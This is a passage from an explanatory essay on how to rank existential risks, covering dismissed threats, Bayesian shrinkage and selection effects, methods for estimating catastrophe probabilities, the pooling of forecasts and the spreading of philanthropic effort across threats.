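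No mirror bacterium exists, so nobody has tested the warning directly, and the scientists gave no probability of extinction. But the threat has quickly gone from obscurity to serious concern. Ord's 2020 table has no row for it, so it could be counted there only under engineered pandemics or unforeseen risks.

### How the five dismissals compare

| Threat | Main grounds for dismissal | Independent support | What happened when people looked again |
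|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Calculation | Strong: later measurements | Dismissal confirmed |
| Colliders | Theory and cosmic rays | Fairly strong: several separate arguments | Faults found and corrected, dismissal kept |
| Grey goo | Expert opinion and engineering forecasts | Limited | Little later scrutiny |
| Solar storms, as an existential risk | Judgment about recovery | Limited | Storm estimates revised, dismissal mostly kept |
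| Mirror bacteria | An assumption about survival in nature | Very little | Dismissal reversed |

The case for dismissing atmospheric ignition grew much stronger over time. In 1942 it depended mainly on Bethe. By the mid-1950s it was also supported by a detailed report and by measurements from people who did not know what the measurements were for. The case for dismissing grey goo never gained comparable support. Smalley's objection was one eminent chemist's view, and Drexler's later argument was about what engineers would want to build.

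Threats mostly received scrutiny when someone had to assess them before going ahead with a project. Physicists had to determine whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere before testing one, and the colliders had opening dates and public critics. Nobody was about to release self-replicating nanomachines or mirror bacteria, so there was less reason to check the reassuring assumptions about them. This pattern is worrying for rankings because an assessor compiling a long list has no such deadline either and may spend only an afternoon on each threat.

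These five cases, one of which was reversed, can't be used to estimate how often dismissals are wrong. They are well known because something interesting happened to them, while thousands of duller dismissals left no record. The reversal doesn't prove that the original dismissal was an error, since the warning about mirror bacteria could itself turn out to be mistaken. The absence of a disaster doesn't prove that a dismissal was right either, because a collider with a one-in-a-million risk would almost certainly have run for 25 years without incident. The list also could not include a dismissal that led to human extinction, since nobody would have survived to record it.

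Even if someone had drawn five dismissals at random and proved them all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 dismissals are wrong would take a random sample of about 3,000 with no errors.

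## How to count dismissed threats

Anyone who uses a ranking has to decide how to count the dismissed threats, even though nobody knows how often assessors dismiss threats wrongly. The user has to ask whether the number of threats an assessor considered should affect how far to trust the top estimate, and whether a dismissed threat might itself belong near the top. The answers can differ, because one of a hundred harmless threats can receive a very high estimate by chance even though none of them belongs on the list.

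### Which dismissals could have gone the other way

titotal includes dismissed threats among the 100 in his simulation. His example is grey goo. Even if assessors dropped it after a back-of-the-envelope calculation, or because a colleague no longer thought it likely, he argues that it still counts, because the calculation might have gone the other way and put grey goo on the list.

This argument is much stronger for some dismissals than for others. Suppose a threat has a true probability of 1 in 10 million. An assessor would estimate it at 1% or more only after an upward error of at least five orders of magnitude. The chance of that depends on the standard deviation of the errors:

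| Standard deviation of the error | Chance that one such threat reaches 1% | Chance that at least one of 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| Two orders of magnitude | 0.6% | 46% |
| One order of magnitude | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 35,000 |

A threat that someone dismissed on a colleague's word should count for more than one that physicists ruled out by measurement, because a hundred quick dismissals could easily have included a false alarm, while a hundred careful ones almost certainly would not.

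### When the other threats make no difference

A result in Bayesian statistics seems to contradict titotal. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that a Bayesian estimate already takes all the data into account, so the estimate is the same whether someone chose the quantity in advance or picked it because it stood out in the data.

*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrated this with simulated drug tests. Each run had ten drugs, with a variance of 1 in their true effects and 4 in the measurement errors. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest result in another 500. In theory, the true effect should average a fifth of the measured one. The simulated figure was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners, so the winners' results were further from the true effects only because they were higher.

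The same holds for threats if the assessor knows the prior and the errors are independent. A 1% estimate then needs the same correction whether the assessor considered ten threats or a thousand. A larger pool tends to produce a higher top estimate, which is why the overestimate grew with the pool in titotal's simulation. But shrinkage already corrects higher estimates by more. Under these conditions, an estimate's rank adds no evidence of overestimation beyond its height, although titotal argued that coming first in a noisy ranking is such evidence.

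However, knowing the prior requires a lot of information. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, compares it to having already seen the true effects of thousands of drugs. He drew samples of different sizes from a bell curve, and even 1,000 values gave only a fair picture of its shape. He calls the results for nine other drugs "paltry" by comparison. Assessors of existential risks have not seen the true probability of any threat.

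In *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, Kristensen and Parner (2025) say that Dawid, Senn and others agree that Bayesian inference appears immune to selection because the prior treats the true values as independent. In *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, Harville (2022) also challenges the conventional view that Bayesians never need to adjust for selection.

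The immunity also disappears if the prior is badly wrong. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulated measurements of 100,000 genes and selected the 932 with the most extreme results. The 95% intervals contained the true value for 95% of the selected genes with the correct prior, but for only 65% with a flat prior, which treats every value as equally plausible. An assessor who takes raw estimates at face value is in effect using a flat prior, so cannot rely on Dawid's result.

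### Discarded estimates of the same threat

Even with a known prior, an assessor who makes several estimates of *one* threat and reports only the highest leaves out relevant information. In Senn's example, someone takes 200 measurements of a single drug, splits them into ten batches and reports only the best batch. All ten batches measure the same true effect, so the other nine are also evidence about it.

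*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for online experiments at Meta. A suitable prior is enough if the company tests many different product changes and reports the successes, but the analysis must also allow for the selection if the company tests one change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests.

Suppose an assessor estimates the risk from AI in ten independent ways, with errors of two orders of magnitude, and publishes the highest result. That result will be about 1,200 times too high on average. Shrinking it as if it were the only estimate would remove only part of the error, so the assessor should combine all ten.

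Something similar can happen across a whole field. In conversation notes included in Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), Carl Shulman, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, remarked that people who think existential risks are larger are more likely to write about them. The published estimates for a threat may therefore be too high as a group, and counting dismissed threats would not reveal this.

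### Learning the prior from a list with a cutoff

The candidate pool matters most when the assessor has to estimate the prior from it. Suppose an assessor considers 100 threats. As in Senn's example, the true values have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 4, but on a logarithmic scale. The raw estimates then have a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of 2.24 orders of magnitude. The assessor publishes the ten estimates above 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) and dismisses the other 90.

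The top tenth of a bell curve begins 1.28 standard deviations above the middle and averages 1.755 above it. So:

- the middle of the whole pool is −4 − 1.28 × 2.24 = −6.9, or about 1 in 7 million;
- the published estimates average −6.9 + 1.755 × 2.24 = −2.9 (allowing for rounding), or about 1 in 900.

A reader who infers the prior from the published list would centre it four orders of magnitude too high. A threat estimated at 1% would then have an adjusted median of about 1 in 570, instead of about 1 in 780,000 with the correct centre.

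The list also understates how much threats differ. The published estimates have a variance of only about 0.85, because the cutoff removed all the low ones. Subtracting the error variance of 4 gives a negative number, as if the threats did not differ at all.

An assessor can repair this without a number for every dismissed threat. It is enough to record that each estimate fell below the cutoff, which statisticians call censored data. If *c* is the logarithm of the cutoff, and *m*, *t* and *s* are the centre of the prior, its standard deviation and that of the errors, then

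probability of a dismissal = Φ((*c* − *m*)/√(*s*² + *t*²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than *z* standard deviations above the middle. The assessor looks for the values of *m* and *t* that best explain both the published numbers and the dismissals.

In the example, the published estimates average 1.06 orders of magnitude above the cutoff. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 0.473 standard deviations above its lower edge, so the standard deviation is 1.06/0.473, or 2.24. This recovers the variance of 5, the true variance of 1 and the centre of −6.9. With only ten published estimates, a real calculation would be much rougher and would still need a separate figure for the error variance.

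Dismissals based on less accurate estimates deserve less weight. If a colleague's hunch has a larger error than a calculation, *s* is larger for a threat dismissed on a hunch. As *s* grows, the probability of a dismissal approaches one half regardless of where the prior is centred, so the dismissal provides less information about the prior.

The next table keeps the ten published threats, the cutoff and the variances the same and changes only the number of dismissals:

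| Threats considered | Dismissed | Centre of the prior | Adjusted median for a 1% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 50 | 40 | 1 in 760,000 | 1 in 130,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 780,000 |
| 200 | 190 | 1 in 48 million | 1 in 3.5 million |

The expected probability is about eight times the median in every row, so it changes by the same factor. Increasing the number of dismissed threats from 10 to 190 lowers the corrected figure almost 900-fold. So titotal is right that dismissed threats count when nobody knows the prior, but not for the reason he gives. They count because they are evidence of how rare dangerous threats are, even if their own estimates had no realistic chance of ranking first.

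Dismissals don't always lower the top estimate. In another example, Senn supposed that the drugs belong to a family with an unknown average. The original prior was centred on zero, but the best drug scored 3 and the others averaged 1. Ignoring the others gives the best drug an adjusted value of 2. If all the drugs in the family have the same true effect, the 99 other results lower that value to about 1. If their effects differ widely, the other results can raise it slightly above 2, because the family did better than expected. Likewise, if an assessor expected to dismiss 95 threats out of 100 and dismissed only 80, the assessor should raise the prior.

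### When the same people dismiss everything

Ninety dismissals are weaker evidence if they all reflect the same opinions. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* estimates reveals the centre of the pool only as precisely as this many independent ones:

effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ninety estimates are worth about nine independent ones if their correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. The formula is for numerical estimates, but shared opinions weaken threshold data in much the same way. A colleague who rates every unusual threat a hundred times too low can produce a long list of dismissals, and an assessor who treats the dismissals as independent will shrink the top estimate too far.

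Early work at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) shows how easily opinions can be shared. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) says that most of the people Open Philanthropy could find who made broad comparisons of global catastrophic risks had connections to effective altruism. Its general review of these risks relied mainly on conversations with Shulman and with Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

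### How likely a wrong dismissal is

A dismissed threat might also be one of the largest. Suppose its true probability is 1 in 1,000, the figure Ord gives for nuclear war, and the assessor drops every threat estimated at below 1 in a million. The assessor would then wrongly drop this threat only if the estimate were more than three orders of magnitude too low. If the errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the estimate would have to be more than 1.5 standard deviations too low, which has about a 7% chance of happening.

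| Standard deviation of the error | Cutoff of 1 in a million | Cutoff of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude | 0.1% | 16% |
| Two orders | 7% | 31% |
| Three orders | 16% | 37% |

A strict cutoff for publication therefore makes the list look tidy but has a considerable drawback. A second assessor can help a lot. If the two assessors make independent errors and the threat is dropped only when both put it below one in a million, the 7% falls to about 0.4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 2%, and if the second assessor defers to the first, it stays at 7%.

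The 7% is the chance that an assessor dismisses a threat this dangerous. The share of dismissed threats that are this dangerous differs because it also depends on how many such threats exist. Under titotal's power law, 100 threats include an average of only 0.01 with a true probability above 1 in 1,000, so the chance that the assessor has dismissed such a threat among the 100 is below 1 in 1,000. titotal therefore thinks that assessors are probably vastly underestimating some threats, but that these are still unlikely to cause extinction.

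A wider prior is less reassuring. If it is centred on one in a million with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, about half of the 100 threats fall below the cutoff. There is about a 20% chance that at least one of those has a true probability above 1 in 1,000.

### Recording the reasons

An assessor cannot use dismissals as threshold data, or reconsider them, without a record of what was dismissed and why. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires such a record for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for nuclear waste in New Mexico. An application must identify all events that might affect the site, identify which of them the risk assessment includes, and document why it leaves out the rest. The assessment may ignore events with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring over 10,000 years. That is about one in a million per century, the same as the lower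 cutoff in the examples of wrong dismissals. The requirement also applies to recertification, so the operator has to justify its omissions again.

It is much easier to list everything that could disturb one underground site than everything that could end humanity. But distinguishing between the candidate pool, the published list and the reasons they differ would work equally well for existential risks.

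Open Philanthropy did some of this voluntarily. Its researchers began with shallow investigations, in which they talked to a few experts and read background material. Berger explained why several threats seemed less promising. Antibiotic resistance was unlikely to threaten civilisation because humanity had lived without antibiotics until about 1940. Volcanic eruptions looked more worrying than asteroids, but nobody could predict or prevent them.

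The argument about antibiotics concerns how much damage the threat could do, so it can go into the calculation as a dismissal. The argument about volcanoes is about what a donor could achieve, so it doesn't show whether the probability fell below a cutoff. A reader who didn't know these reasons might count both as evidence that most threats are improbable.

Open Philanthropy's public record was incomplete. In its 2015 update, it linked to a summary of its priorities and reasoning, but said it had finished many investigations without writing them up. It also describes a "long internal list" of causes, from which it investigates those that seem likely to stand out. It probably makes its quickest dismissals when choosing from that list, where outsiders cannot see them.

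GiveWell's later index of the investigations fills one gap. Berger had hoped to examine nanotechnology in 2014, and the index includes an investigation of atomically precise manufacturing, so readers at least know that someone looked at the threat.

### Deciding when to look again

AI risk was nearly dismissed because of expert opinion. Berger wrote in 2014 that most academic AI researchers did not seem to see a substantial risk from the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents, and that he would normally defer to them. He hesitated partly because he had not seen a rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers supporting their lack of concern. In a note on the same post, Karnofsky considered the cause more promising than Berger did.

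In January 2015 two people attended a conference on AI risk on Open Philanthropy's behalf. Many experts signed an open letter afterwards, which Open Philanthropy took as fairly clear evidence that people with relevant expertise saw real risks worth preparing for. It called the conference a "major update" and made AI one of its priorities. Berger had identified the missing evidence, so his colleagues could recognise it when some arrived, which shows the value of recording what a judgment depends on. But the letter was expert opinion and contained no probability.

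An assessor could write down such a trigger for every dismissed threat. For volcanoes, the trigger might be a reliable way to predict large eruptions. For a technology that seems infeasible, it might be a working prototype of the hardest component, although that could leave little time to respond. Open questions can serve the same purpose. Berger asked how credible the existing estimates of solar storm damage were, and Open Philanthropy later commissioned Roodman's review.

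Triggers only work for changes in the world that someone foresees, so they would not reveal an arithmetic mistake in the original dismissal. Regular reviews can help find such mistakes, but Open Philanthropy describes periodic reviews of its chosen focus areas, not of the causes it rejected. Reviewing only the chosen causes can correct overestimates of those causes, but it leaves wrong dismissals uncorrected.

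Rechecking a random sample is a more direct test, but it is a poor way to find one bad dismissal. If one of 90 dismissals is seriously wrong, a sample of 20 has only a 22% chance of including it. Rechecking is more useful for measuring the size of the errors. If new assessors independently re-estimate 20 threats drawn from the whole pool, including the published ones, the difference between the old and new estimates has a variance of 2*s*². Dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2 therefore gives *s*. With 20 threats, the result would typically be within about 16% of the true value, or 0.3 orders of magnitude if *s* is 2. The method would not detect errors that both groups of assessors share.

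Mudd and colleagues compared the results of 167 Meta experiments with later repeats of the same experiments. Shrinking the original results toward a common centre reduced their average distance from the repeats by 12%, and a more flexible method reduced it by 21%. We can't check estimates of extinction risk this way, because nobody can repeat an extinction.

### How much to leave in the residual category

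Even if the assessor handles each dismissal sensibly, the dismissed threats can add up to a substantial risk. In the example with ten published threats and 90 dismissed ones, the expected totals are:

| | Average per threat | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 published threats | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 90 dismissed threats | 1 in 780,000 | 1 in 8,600 |

On average, a published threat is six times as dangerous as a dismissed one, but there are nine times as many dismissed threats, so they make up about 60% of the total risk. If the errors had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude instead of two, and the assessor still published the top tenth, the share would be about 36%. It would also be smaller if the true probabilities varied more widely, because a few very dangerous threats would then account for most of the risk, and the assessor would be less likely to dismiss them.

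An assessor who drops the 90 threats without adding a residual category treats their combined risk as zero. The residual row should contain their combined expected probability, and a separate row should cover threats nobody has thought of. Ord's table has two such rows, although his "other" category lists threats he took seriously and does not cover everything he dismissed.

A residual category may outrank every named threat without giving a donor an obvious project to fund. But some precautions work against many threats. In 2015 Open Philanthropy was considering work on food security, forecasting future risks and society's general resilience to shocks. In a 2014 review, it also mentioned protecting people and knowledge so that survivors could rebuild. A donor can support these precautions without knowing which of the 90 dismissals was wrong, though they would do little against a threat that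 leaves no survivors.

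## Methods for comparing threats with very different uncertainty

Estimates of asteroid risk draw on counts of asteroids and craters, while estimates of AI risk rest mostly on argument. Shrinkage can correct for this difference by pulling the less certain estimates more strongly toward a prior, but it needs a prior and an error size for every threat. Assessors who agree on those can still rank the threats differently if one compares medians and another compares means.

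### Where the numbers come from

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. (The review first appeared in 2020.) They judged ten methods on four criteria:

- rigour, or how well a method uses the limited evidence;
- uncertainty, or how well it handles and reports doubt;
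- accessibility, or how easily a small research group can use it;
- utility, or how much the results help with policy and communication.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
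| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys weighted by skill | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The main analytical approach is the doomsday argument, which uses our apparent position in human history to infer how long humanity will last. Bayesian networks extend fault trees by allowing causes to influence each other.

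The ratings are informal, but they show why it is awkward to rank all the threats in a single list. The best method, adapting a large model, is available only for threats such as climate change and asteroids, which scientists already model for other reasons. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that there is still no standard way to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

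Data doesn't guarantee agreement either. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the chance that research on influenza would cause a pandemic, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. The model multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails.

Beard and colleagues complain mainly that researchers keep citing poor estimates when better ones exist. One popular figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Several sources cite a 2006 working paper for a probability of extinction, although its author never published it and no copy is online.

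People can misdescribe even a careful estimate when they repeat it. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes Ord's 1 in 6 as the probability of human extinction, but Ord's figure also covers collapses and dystopias that leave people alive. The paper presents this figure next to a March 2026 Metaculus forecast of a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. Some of the gap between the two figures comes from their different definitions.

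Beard and colleagues wanted more structured discussion, especially about AI. One structured method is the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. Good questioning can also keep experts from dismissing a threat too quickly. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to reject the idea. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and what such a disease would have to be like. Only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it.

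### The chance of the event and the chance that it is bad enough

Seth Baum replied to the review in a paper that he summarises in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (GCRI is the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute). He pointed out that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severity above the threshold, given the event)

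Beard and colleagues set the threshold for existential risk at the collapse of civilisation. Most of the studies they reviewed did not estimate the chance of such a collapse, so by the review's definition those studies did not measure existential risk. Baum concluded that researchers need to study what happens to the survivors.

The formula also shows that a risk estimate can remain very uncertain even when one of its factors is well measured. Suppose assessors can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth with an error of 0.1 orders of magnitude, but the chance that an impact ends humanity only with an error of one. If the errors are independent, the error in the product is √(0.1² + 1²), or 1.005 orders of magnitude, nearly all of it from the second estimate.

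The existential risk from asteroids at least 10 kilometres across can't be higher than the chance that one hits Earth, which astronomers estimate at about 1 in 1.5 million per century. We have no comparable upper limit for the risk from AI.

Baum noticed that the methods with the best ratings for quality were the hardest to use. Weighted surveys are an exception because they rate poorly on nearly everything. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted this trade-off but thought the field could easily improve both quality and ease of use. An assessor can state assumptions and give a range with little extra work, but many of the sources in the review had done neither properly.

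### Means and medians

Suppose an assessor's median estimate of a speculative threat's probability is 0.1%, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean is 0.1% × 10^1.15, or about 1.4%, which is 14 times the median. About a quarter of this mean comes from impossible values above 100%, and counting them as 100% lowers the mean to 1.2%.

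Now compare this with a grounded threat that has a higher median and a much narrower spread:

| | Speculative threat | Grounded threat |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.33% |
| Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | 1 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 1.2% | 0.42% |

The grounded threat ranks first by median, but the speculative one ranks first by mean. The mean is the relevant measure for a donor who wants to prevent as much expected harm as possible. A fair bet on the speculative threat would also use its mean probability, 1.2%.

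However, the mean depends heavily on the part of the distribution that assessors know least about. Half of the 1.2% mean comes from a less than 2% chance that the true probability is above 13%. An assessor who rules out such values will get a much lower mean and almost the same median. It is therefore best to report both, along with the highest probability the assessor considers possible.

### Pooling forecasts

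The same choice arises when several people estimate one threat. Suppose three forecasters put its probability at one in a million, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is 3.4%. The main alternative is to convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the three odds and take the cube root. This geometric mean of odds gives about 0.05%, which is about 70 times lower than the arithmetic mean.

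Almost all of the arithmetic mean comes from the forecaster who said 1 in 10. If the lowest forecast fell from one in a million to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall tenfold. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero. This is a practical problem because some participants in the 2022 tournament answered zero.

If forecasters hold incompatible theories, one of which is right, and each theory is equally likely, the chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. The geometric mean is a better estimate of the true odds when the forecasters are all judging the same evidence and their errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low on a logarithmic scale.

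Even in the second case, the geometric mean may not be the right probability to use in a decision. If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the pooled estimate's error still has a standard deviation of about 1.15 orders of magnitude. Averaging over that uncertainty, with no other prior, brings the probability back up from 0.05% to about 1.2%.

Forecasters of nuclear war have faced this choice too. One agreed, in a reply included in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, that a geometric mean would lower their estimate a bit. The same forecaster called nuclear war close to a textbook case of uncertainty without statistics to go on, although titotal treats it as one of the better-grounded threats.

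### An attempt to dissolve AI risk

A 2022 essay for a competition run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, tried to "dissolve" AI risk by accounting for uncertainty. Its author asked 42 people from online forums to estimate the probability of six steps toward an AI catastrophe, such as whether alignment is hard and whether humanity could stop a system that seeks power. The author then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each made by picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers.

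A low answer at any one step makes the product low, however high the other answers are. About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%. The geometric mean of odds across all the forecasts was 1.6%, which the author presented as the best estimate, and the arithmetic mean was about 9.6%.

Critics objected to the essay's use of the geometric mean of odds. Suppose a game has either a 1% or a 49% chance of a win, and both are equally likely. The true chance is 25%, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth taking. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, so anyone who relied on it would turn the bet down. Another critic pointed out that the essay gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%. That alone implies an overall risk of at least 2.7%, which is higher than the essay's headline figure.

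The uncertainty in the essay's estimates didn't lower the expected risk. If the steps are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however uncertain each step is.

A separate objection was that the steps are not independent. Someone who is optimistic about one step may be optimistic about all of them, and picking answers from different people breaks that link. The author checked by keeping each person's answers together:

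| Method | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

When the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers at each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Critics said that a chain of six necessary steps leaves out other routes to disaster. The author agreed that the model's structure needed its own analysis.

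The geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool forecasts from people with similar evidence. The essay's artificial forecasts instead represent different ways the world might be, so its 1.6% is a poor guide to how much AI risk to plan for. The 9.6% would be better if the survey answers were sound.

### Ranges and the chance that one threat is larger

A range gives readers more information than a single number, but assessors have to combine ranges correctly. Suppose two factors each have a 90% range that extends a factor of 10 either way. Multiplying the extremes gives a range that extends a factor of 100 either way. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the correct 90% range for the product extends a factor of about 26, because the two factors are seldom both extreme in the same direction. With five such factors, multiplying the extremes gives 100,000,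 while the correct figure is about 170.

An ordinary range comes from a probability distribution, but assessors who can't defend one can use imprecise probabilities, which give only a lower and an upper limit. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, considered a version in which the weight of each piece of evidence is divided among support for survival, support for extinction, and an uncommitted remainder. In an illustration by Beard and colleagues, evidence that humans can adapt to environmental change gives 30% support to survival over the next 1,000 years and 10% to extinction. The other 60% is uncommitted, so the probability of extinction is between 10% and 70%.

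Imprecise probabilities often leave threats unranked. If the probability of one threat lies between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10, and that of another between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, neither is clearly larger. A donor who compares the upper limits will choose the first, and one who compares the lower limits will choose the second. Leaving the threats unranked accurately reflects the evidence, but the donor still needs a rule for choosing between them.

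Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining several methods and showing all the results to a panel before asking for its overall judgment. Beard and colleagues feared that this would blend very different approaches and lose the strengths of each.

Another option is to report confidence separately from probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one set of terms for how likely something is and another for how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. A ranking could add a column for confidence, so readers could tell a well-supported estimate of 1 in 1,000 from a guess of 1 in 1,000.

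Assessors can also report the chance that one threat is larger than another. If both logarithms follow bell curves and the errors are independent,

P(A larger than B) = Φ((*a* − *b*)/√(*s*ₐ² + *s*_b²))

where *a* and *b* are the logarithms of the medians, *s*ₐ and *s*_b are the standard deviations, and Φ is the bell curve's cumulative share. In the example with medians of 0.1% and 0.33%, the speculative threat has a 31% chance of being the larger one, even though its mean is almost three times as high.

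The next table applies the formula to Ord's estimates. It assumes errors of two orders of magnitude for AI and engineered pandemics, and one for nuclear war and asteroids. The last column applies the formula after shrinking the estimates toward a prior centred on one in a million with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude.

| Claim | Chance it is right, raw estimates | Chance it is right, after shrinkage |
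|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics are a larger risk than nuclear war | 75% | 30% |
| AI is a larger risk than asteroids | 99% | 81% |

The second claim still holds when the method changes, but the first doesn't. Readers could not tell this from a simple ranking. Correlated errors would also change these figures. If the estimates for two threats have the same spread and highly correlated errors, assessors can be fairly sure which threat is larger while having little idea how large either one is.

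### Why hard-to-analyse threats stay near the top

Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, observed that specialists worry most about the threats that are hardest to analyse. When people first hear of a possible danger, they might reasonably give it a 10% chance of being disastrous. Garfinkel thinks that if they could study it properly, they would have about a 90% chance of becoming less worried. Climate scientists have models and records of past temperature changes, whereas people who study AI have loose analogies, abstract arguments and current systems that may differ greatly from future ones, so they find it hard to rule the danger out.

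AI might therefore rank first mainly because it is hard to study. Garfinkel argues that worrying about it can still be rational. Suppose full knowledge of a threat would lower its probability to 0.1% in nine cases out of ten and raise it to 99.1% in the tenth. The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 99.1% = 10%. Someone without that knowledge should stay at 10%, while expecting that a better-informed person would probably be less worried. A threat that researchers have studied and found harmless should rank far lower.

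In Garfinkel's account the 10% can be correct, whereas under the optimizer's curse the top estimate is too high on average. The main question is whether 10% was a sensible starting estimate. A 10% estimate can't be right for every threat in a large candidate pool, because if 100 independent threats each had a 10% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 38,000.

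Garfinkel acknowledges that starting points matter a great deal when later evidence can't change people's estimates much. Some people treat doom as the default and ask how the world would look different if AI were *not* going to kill everyone. Others, including Garfinkel, start with a low probability of doom and want arguments for raising it. This difference alone may lead the two groups to rank risks differently.

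### When more research is worth paying for

A wide range of probability estimates is a reason to do research only if the result could change what someone does. Suppose a donor can reduce either of two risks by the same fraction. The first has a well-known probability of 0.5%. The second's probability has a 10% chance of being 10% and a 90% chance of being 0.01%, for an average of about 1%. Without research, the donor should work on the second.

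If a study could reveal the second threat's true probability, the donor would switch to the first threat nine times out of ten. The average risk of the threat the donor worked on would rise to 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or 1.45%. This is a 44% improvement, so the study would be worth up to about 30% of the budget. If the study had only a 20% chance of revealing the true probability, it would be worth up to 8%. If the first threat had a probability of 0.001%, the study would be worth nothing to this donor, because the second threat would be the better choice whatever the study found.

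Garfinkel's point limits the value of such studies, because research often can't settle questions about the threats we have the most to learn about. But in a comment on titotal's post, Jack_S thought uncertainty could favour speculative work, because good research on a neglected threat can help many other people decide whether to work on it.

According to GCRI's summary, quantifying a risk matters only when it affects decisions. For example, an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the risk's probability. Baum also says decision-makers often care less about the final number than about what they can learn from the analysis behind it.

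### When to spread effort across threats

titotal concludes that it is "straight up crazy" to put all one's effort into a single existential risk, given how little anyone knows. Some commenters agreed, and one thought that spreading effort followed trivially from the optimizer's curse. Another, simon, replied that it doesn't. Even after shrinkage, a donor who wants to reduce as much expected risk as possible may still do best to pick only one threat.

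The stronger reason to spread effort is diminishing returns, meaning that each additional dollar spent on a threat achieves less than the one before. Suppose both threats in the earlier example are equally easy to reduce and nobody else is working on them. The best share of the budget for the speculative threat then depends on the returns and on whether the donor uses the means (1.2% and 0.42%) or the medians (0.1% and 0.33%):

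| How spending reduces risk | Speculative threat's share, using means | Using medians |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar achieves the same | 100% | 0% |
| Four times the money achieves twice as much | 89% | 8% |
| Each doubling of the money adds the same amount | 74% | 23% |

The spread affects the first column only by raising the mean. Two donors with the same mean estimates and the same returns should divide their money the same way, even if one is much less certain than the other.

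As simon pointed out, diminishing returns matter more for a whole movement than for one person. A small donor's money hardly changes how crowded a field is, so the donor can give it all to the threat where the next dollar does the most good. A large foundation may have to spread its money because it would otherwise exhaust the best opportunities.

Donors can have other reasons to diversify. Some would accept a lower expected benefit to avoid the risk of spending all their money on a threat that turns out to be harmless. Applicants may also exaggerate their estimates if they know that a funder gives everything to the applicant with the highest estimate. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy said that it divided its work between teams with different worldviews to avoid betting the whole institution on one very specific idea of how to do good. She did not claim a rigorous philosophical basis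 for this.

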